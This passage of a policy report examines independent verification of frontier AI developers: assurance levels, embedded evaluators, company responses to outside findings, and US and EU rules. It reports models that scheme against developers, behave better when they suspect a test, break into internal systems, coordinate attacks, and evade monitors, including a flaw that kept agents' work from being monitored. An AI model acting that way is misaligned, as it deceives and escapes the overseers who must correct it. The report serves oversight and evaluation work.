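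Interviews can turn up things nobody wrote down. The verifier should talk to the testers without the developer present, starting with the three who thought six successes were serious. It can then publish what it checked, what it couldn't check and whether the evidence supported the claim. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors at this stage without giving them undue influence over the conclusions.

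Finally, the verifier returns to check the fixes. In the hypothetical test, the verifier would try new attacks on the filter that the developer added on March 17.

Rerunning a developer's test is different from running a new one. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading AI evaluations the way biologists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For example, a test may show that cells contain less of a protein after a treatment. This doesn't prove that the treatment stopped the cells from making the protein, because they may be breaking it down faster.

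A verifier who reran the 40 questions and got similar results would confirm the developer's measurement, but would not show that 40 questions in English were a good test of the danger. If the verifier wrote new questions in Chinese and the best method worked on 15 of them, the developer's figure would still be true but much less reassuring. A good result on the new questions, however, would not show that the developer had reported the results on the old ones honestly. A thorough verifier would run both sets of questions and report the results separately.

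Outside testers have mostly run new tests. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5, for example, it learned something about the model but did not check Anthropic's tests.

### Four levels of assurance

Verification can be quick or extremely thorough, and readers need to know which they are getting. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, auditors check more of what they would otherwise assume, which takes more time and money. The last column of the table applies the levels to the sentence "external testers found no serious issues", using the invented stress test.

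| Level | Access and time | Confidence | What an auditor could establish about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system; the shortest audit | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | The testers exist, and the report they gave the developer contains nothing worse than six successes |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as the model; a longer audit | Less depends on the company's statements | The logs and invoices match the reported hours, and the managers who approved the release knew that three testers disagreed |
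| AAL-3 | Deeper access and more direct checks; longer again | The auditor makes fewer assumptions still | The developer left out no other round of testing, and the released model behaves like checkpoint 7 |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access and the longest audit | The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Nobody faked the logs, swapped the model or hid a worse result |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 equal to the best existing practice. Published test windows from that period ran from a few days to about three weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also called for research and trials to overcome the technical and organisational barriers that still made AAL-3 and AAL-4 unfeasible. AAL-4 is hard to reach because, to rule out deception,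 an auditor would have to know that the company had handed over all the relevant records and that the model on the test computer was the one customers use.

Even an AAL-4 audit of this one sentence would show only that 12 people had attacked the model as described and had found what the developer said they found, not that the model was safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge a company's practices against outside standards as well as check its claims. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Auditors with that scope could have asked why OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

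An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the hypothetical developer replaced its filter in April, a finding about the March filter would lapse. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

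### Why testing the final checkpoint is too late

Apollo Research argues that tests shortly before a public release come too late, and notes that METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release.

Part of the argument is that a model can cause harm before it is released. Developers use their strongest models internally, often long before release, to write code and run experiments. A model with bad aims could set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. In the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator given access to the unreleased model a week before its launch would have received it after the attack.

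Apollo's other reasons are that testing a finished model can't show how well the company's own monitoring works, and that the model may recognise the test. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models, but also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. This made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. An evaluator with only the finished model has little to compare such a result with. Earlier checkpoints and records of the model's everyday work would let the evaluator see whether the good behaviour appeared at the same time as the remarks about testing, and whether it continued in work that didn't look like a test.

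Apollo and METR stand to get more access if developers accept this argument, but the incidents of summer 2026 strongly support it. Late tests are still useful. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Customers also use the final version, with its final filters and instructions, so someone has to test that version for ways it could harm them.

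### Embedded evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedding evaluators inside the developer. They would have employee-like access to the company's computer systems, staff and documents, and would usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat production.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to ongoing access of this kind for a team such as METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.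 Later that month, several companies separately agreed with the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators.

None of these promises settled what the evaluators would do all day. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

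- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.
- Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- People would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

An evaluator with only the final checkpoint could examine the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. To test the first, it would need the training tasks, to look for any where a model scored well by, for example, switching off a monitor. The third claim is the easiest to disprove, because one attempt is enough, but it is very hard to confirm, because someone would have to search the records of everything the model did inside the company and know that the records were complete. Anthropic missed one of its own models' break-ins in its first search. For the fourth claim, an evaluator could have a model reason about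 deceiving its developers and see whether the company's monitors noticed.

This design makes the evaluator's report easier to judge, because a reader can see which of the four claims held up under testing and which the evaluator couldn't test. A general statement that a team was broadly satisfied after four months on site would not show this.

### Minimum conditions

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions.

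Evaluators must be independent. The developer can't own them, govern them or have other significant business ties to them, and their pay can't depend on their findings. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the developer's staff. The evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak freely to the developer's board. The developer may ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and public safety.

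The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, if they reach unflattering conclusions. The last requires that evaluators get the same access senior employees have for comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's own standard for the terms of an evaluation, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it, and Transluce will use it in its report on OpenAI to document the conditions it worked under. A common format should let readers compare conditions across evaluators, even where their contracts differ. But reporting bad terms in a standard format doesn't oblige a developer to grant better ones.

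Many of the signatories work for organisations that would do the embedding, so they have an interest in generous access and secure funding. Their conditions are still close to NASA's three kinds of independence, which engineers developed for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

### What has happened since September

Anthropic acted first, announcing on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that a specialist AI business owned by Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026),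 the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. SecureBio is also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's four agreements followed in November and gave narrower access. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Apollo's pilot is organised around its four claims, and it plans two public reports, one on training and one on the rest. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considered the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could find evidence against its first claim but could hardly confirm it, since the incentive might be in another part of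 the training or in another model.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the forum's conditions on access, and the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models falls short on transparency. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears closer to meeting the conditions, at least on paper.

### METR's assessments in 2026

METR's work during 2026 gives the best indication so far of what verification can achieve inside a developer. In March, alongside its exercise with four developers, METR went further at Anthropic, where one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

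The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could cause the system to misclassify agents' work, making that work much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing a finished model from outside would have had almost no chance of finding it. But one person examined some of the monitors for three weeks, so the assessment can't show how well the rest worked.

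In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. When the first set of transcripts was too limited, they asked for a more comprehensive one, and they could ask staff how the company had put the data together. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a few people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account of how the agents in the attack coordinated is valuable, but OpenAI controlled much of the evidence behind it.

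The most ambitious exercise ran at Anthropic from August to October. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, which matters because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

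As an independent verifier, METR confirmed Anthropic's main conclusion and cast doubt on another, and the public learned about both. Without METR, readers would have had only Anthropic's account.

Readers still have to take much of METR's account on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible aim, but readers would need details of how a company speeds up its research to check METR's reasoning. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

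A company that can't veto a report can still remove most of the evidence for its conclusions. This is better than a veto, because readers know what METR concluded and that evidence is missing. The missing evidence might not have settled the question. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

Two documents from the same evaluator can be very different. A smaller review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers had no access to the systems the report described. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but it can find a false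 statement only if the report contradicts itself or something already public.

METR now proposes that developers work with it to find out how much automation is speeding up AI research, whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and what can be learned from the company's internal incidents. The last question includes whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems.

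### Finding enough independent evaluators

Very few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to move staff from other work, such as testing models before release. They expect capacity to grow with demand, and suggest standard contracts and shared methods to reduce the effort each assessment takes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations work together or subcontract parts of an audit. The money from Anthropic and Accenture should help. But it takes years to learn how these models are trained and how tests of them go wrong, and most people who have this knowledge work for the developers.

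*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges had already argued in September that it would not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also thinks METR is too small, and that Anthropic can take away any power it has.

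METR's behaviour is its best defence on the first point. It takes no payment, discloses its ties, and in November publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Friendship could still soften its judgements, but an evaluator that simply wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have raised that question publicly. The forum's condition that several organisations take part would help more, since they are unlikely to all have the same personal ties.

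Payment is a bigger problem with Accenture. Anthropic's principles exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company, and it wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under a pooled system, which does not exist yet, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators.

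Without independent verification, a developer can shop around for a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't reward an auditor with an easier contract. People would also have to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Requiring developers to announce each engagement when it began would help too, because a company that dismissed an evaluator halfway through would then have to explain why.

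None of this addresses Gyges's last point, that a developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away. OpenAI's agreements in November fell short of Altman's promise in September, which shows how quickly a voluntary commitment can shrink.

### Secrets and lawsuits

Developers have good reason to worry about letting outsiders move freely around their offices. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about a new training method, or learn how engineers solve a problem without seeing a document about it. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, supervised access and checks on what leaves the building. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor, like the one-year ban on some senior American bank examiners taking jobs at banks they have supervised. With strict enough rules, an embedded evaluator could be less of a risk than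 an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because a company that lets an outsider study a model's internal activity from elsewhere has to open a connection that a thief might use. Technical methods may help when evaluators work remotely. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*), which can in principle keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. Such environments suit a fixed set of questions much better than an investigation, in which the evaluator doesn't know in advance what to ask.

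Companies may also fear what evaluators will find. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could similarly end up in a lawsuit. Developers that volunteer for scrutiny take on this risk, which they could avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear it, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide no assurance. They propose agreed procedures for publication and for handling legal demands.

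They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. That seems a bad idea, because the public would then see mostly assessments that went well, just as readers of a leaderboard may see only a company's best variant.

### Access and evidence

The most basic doubt is whether anyone knows how to check the most important claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make structured claims about loss of control that could be clearly confirmed or refuted. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that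 measuring abilities is also becoming harder.

Cotra is right about claims such as "this model will not try to escape human control". But developers also make many simpler claims that an evaluator can already check, such as how many hours the testers worked, whether the monitors cover every team that uses a model, whether the company disclosed all its incidents, and whether managers followed their own rules. METR found real flaws in Anthropic's monitoring without a mature science of alignment. Verifiers should start with these simpler claims, and say plainly when nobody yet knows how to test a claim.

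Cotra proposes making the evidence public, because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine. The redactions in METR's November assessment conflict with this proposal. A second evaluator with the same access could ease the conflict by examining the evidence separately and publishing whether it agreed with the assessment.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. A developer's announcement that six outsiders have desks in its office can be true without showing that its models are safe, though readers may take it as a sign that they are. Readers need the evaluators to report which claims they tested, what would have shown each one false and what they found. Even with excellent access, the evaluators could learn little if they have too few people to read the records or don't know which records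 to ask for.

Outside evaluators could find a serious problem and the company could still go ahead. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's board, but the terms it published don't let it stop a release.

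## What public oversight would add

An outside evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous fault, but someone then has to act on it. Public oversight could add a legal duty to respond and an authority that can step in if the developer doesn't.

### What companies do with outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, counts how often developers publicly act on what outsiders find. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published it on November 18, 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

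They classified 211 of the findings as adverse. Each had to rest on evidence about a model or developer that readers could identify, and describe a possible safety hazard as defined in the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these definitions makes the standard harder for developers to dispute, but probably leaves out harms that the frameworks don't cover.

The researchers also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and said explicitly which finding had prompted it.

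One episode from 2025 seems to fit this definition. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and publicly credited CAISI. A quiet fix would have protected users just as well, but it would not have met the definition.

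A missing public record therefore doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The company may have kept a fix quiet to avoid showing attackers where to look, or fixed the weakness in its next model without noting which report pointed it out. It may also have investigated the finding and concluded that it was wrong. Some of the 154 cases probably have one of these explanations, but outsiders can't tell how many.

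Other gaps in the record could make companies look better than they are. The study covers only published findings, and developers can often block or edit reports about unreleased models. A company can also announce a repair that doesn't work. Belfer Center researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify. So for most of the serious findings, a customer can't find out from the company whether the fault is still there.

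The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but had taken binding action in only one case.

### How other industries handle findings

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American medicine, aviation and finance have such mechanisms, though the overseer has more power in some of these fields than in others.

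Before selling a new drug, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA also inspects factories and gives the manufacturer a written list of any problems. The manufacturer normally has 15 business days to reply before the agency decides whether to send a warning letter, which it publishes.

In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it receives, and explain any refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department, can order airlines to correct an unsafe aircraft.

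Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to pay an outside auditor to examine their accounts, and a separate board inspects the auditors. If the board criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months, then publishes it if the firm hasn't fixed the problem.

The aviation board's power to demand an answer would be the easiest of these to copy. If developers had to answer every serious finding within 90 days, the public record would contain 179 replies instead of 25, even if many were refusals. Nobody would first have to settle how to measure a model's safety. The financial board's 12-month delay suggests how to treat a finding that would help attackers, although a year is far too long for a jailbreak.

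Applying the FDA's drug approval process to frontier models would be harder, because reviewing a new drug usually takes about a year and a model would probably be obsolete by then. Developers can also change a model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

The power to approve a product is also of little use if the authority relies on the manufacturer for its evidence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that the FAA had not fully understood pushed their noses down.

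### Government testers

CAISI and Britain's AISI both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 CAISI, then under a different name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. AISI has tested models since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's safety evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

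Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that most private evaluators never see. But they work mainly for officials, and the public learns less. The UK AI Security Institute's stated mission is to equip governments with an understanding of frontier AI systems. It had been testing models for about two years before it published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

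When the institutes do publish, it is often after the launch. Their joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The American testers found that most of the publicly available jailbreaks they tried got past the model's built-in safeguards.

Neither institute can delay a release on its own authority. AISI is not a regulator, and CAISI has no legal power to demand a model or block one. Both can warn the developer and their governments, and the developer may choose to delay the release.

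CAISI's future is also uncertain because no law establishes it, so an administration that disliked its findings could close it fairly easily. A House committee advanced a bill on June 25, 2026 to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A similar Senate bill would have the centre write voluntary testing standards.

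A government tester could also check a company's risk rating by running a separate test. This would matter most if the company had rated a model's risk too low. But neither institute could then do much beyond telling the company, its own government and, if its agreement with the company allows, the public.

### Rules that already apply

European and American rules on pre-release testing range from binding law to promises. No rule in this table sets a minimum number of testers.

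| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What developers do around a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test for serious risks and reduce them. Signatories of the code also use outside evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
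| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a summary of their risk assessment and of outside evaluators' role | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2, 2026 | May give the government early access | None |
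| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Promise internal controls and outside audits | None |

The European rules are the most demanding. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks. The code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, but they still have to obey the act.

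A signatory to the code should normally bring in independent outside evaluators. It can skip this if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations, so a developer that allowed only ten days would have to defend its choice but would not automatically be in breach.

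The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. It promises to go ahead only if it considers the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria for that decision itself. The AI Office doesn't approve the model before release. Once the model is on the market, the European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

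California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that use a very large amount of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they break the law if they don't follow it or if they make materially false statements about such risks. The state can therefore punish a company for a false system card. But a company can protect itself by promising little, and the law lets it report that no outside evaluators were involved.

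New York's law is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires companies to get its approval before releasing a model.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government asks companies for early access to their models instead of requiring it. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government and the developer choose those partners together.

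Thirty days would be longer than most of the test windows that outside evaluators have reported, but it is a maximum. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model exceptionally good at helping people make biological weapons might never qualify. The order contains no procedure for responding if the government finds a serious problem, and it explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

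Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing or new law. The government soon showed that it could stop a release by other means. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for a broad launch around July 8.

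The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only. It thinks OpenAI agreed partly because of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish, but Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed that plan at the government's request. In practice, the government delayed a frontier model by about 12 days, with no published test result and no procedure for appeal.

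The centre accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### Secrecy and political control

The administration finished its framework for early access in August but did not publish it, and CBS News reported in September that it was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Large developers had an advantage because they had previewed it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

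The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In the Center for American Progress article *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know in October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to AISI, which depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

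Some of this secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to pass it and criminals could learn from the tasks. But the government could publish who makes the decisions, how a company can challenge them and what makes an organisation a trusted partner without revealing any test questions.

Mingyan Liu makes a similar case in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from AI developers. But many work for the defence agencies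 whose decisions they would check, so they would be less independent of the government than of the developers.

Critics from both sides of American politics fear that officials will misuse their influence over releases. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over a model's output. Neither offers evidence that officials have made such a deal over a model's release, though a secret process would make one very hard to detect.

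### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

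The last of these directly assigns responsibility for acting on a finding to the company's directors. They can delay a launch, but they also have a duty to shareholders, who may want it to go ahead.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced a timetable after meeting the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

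The published timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and release its next two models while the audit was still under way. The timetable also doesn't specify how much access the auditors will get, what level of assurance they should provide, or whether anyone outside the company will read their reports. If outside evaluators count as auditors, the deadline may not change much at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have them on site.

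The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure, which may be a stronger incentive than it sounds after the events of June.

### Bills in Congress

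Several members of Congress want to make audits compulsory. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

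In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, with Trahan among its co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

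OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The change is significant, though a company that already pays for outside evaluations would lose little if its competitors had to do the same, and could gain from one national standard instead of many state laws.

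In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for a larger government role, but no bill text. Under her plan, described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and third-party testers would check the models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. An aide suggested dividing the work by expertise, with national security agencies testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons and outside groups testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. Penalties could be civil or criminal.

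Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on separate legislation without her. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard to deal with the differences between state laws.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

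### Who should set the standard

People who favour self-policing point out that the companies understand their models best and can change a bad test in a day. A law could require a test that becomes useless a year later. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) does not argue for self-policing, but it agrees that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend. Voluntary work has also achieved a good deal. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring without a law giving it access, and the companies disclosed most of the summer's hacking incidents.

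Self-policing is weak because the companies keep control of the evidence. They also largely decide how to interpret it, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes. Careful companies have to compete with careless ones, and a company that waits a month for an evaluator may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

Another option is for the government to license private verifiers. A public body would decide what a safe developer must be able to show, approve organisations to check it, and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. The verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government department and update their methods without waiting for new legislation. An article in Fortune (2026) compares them to financial auditors and argues that they would make it possible to insure against AI disasters by giving insurers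 a trusted outside source on which to base prices, which they currently lack.

Finance also shows how this can go wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. Many investments with top ratings later failed. A licensing body could reduce this risk by choosing each developer's verifier and repeating a sample of the verifiers' checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and do more to protect AI companies than the public. A company could use a weak verifier's certificate as a defence in court.

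Binding government standards would be the best way to deal with a company that refuses to cooperate, because only a state can compel a developer to hand over a model, fine it for lying or order it to stop. But officials need to know when to use these powers, and many of the people who could advise them work for the developers. Public testers also make mistakes. In the summer of 2026, AISI's hacking tests let models take unauthorised actions on the open internet.

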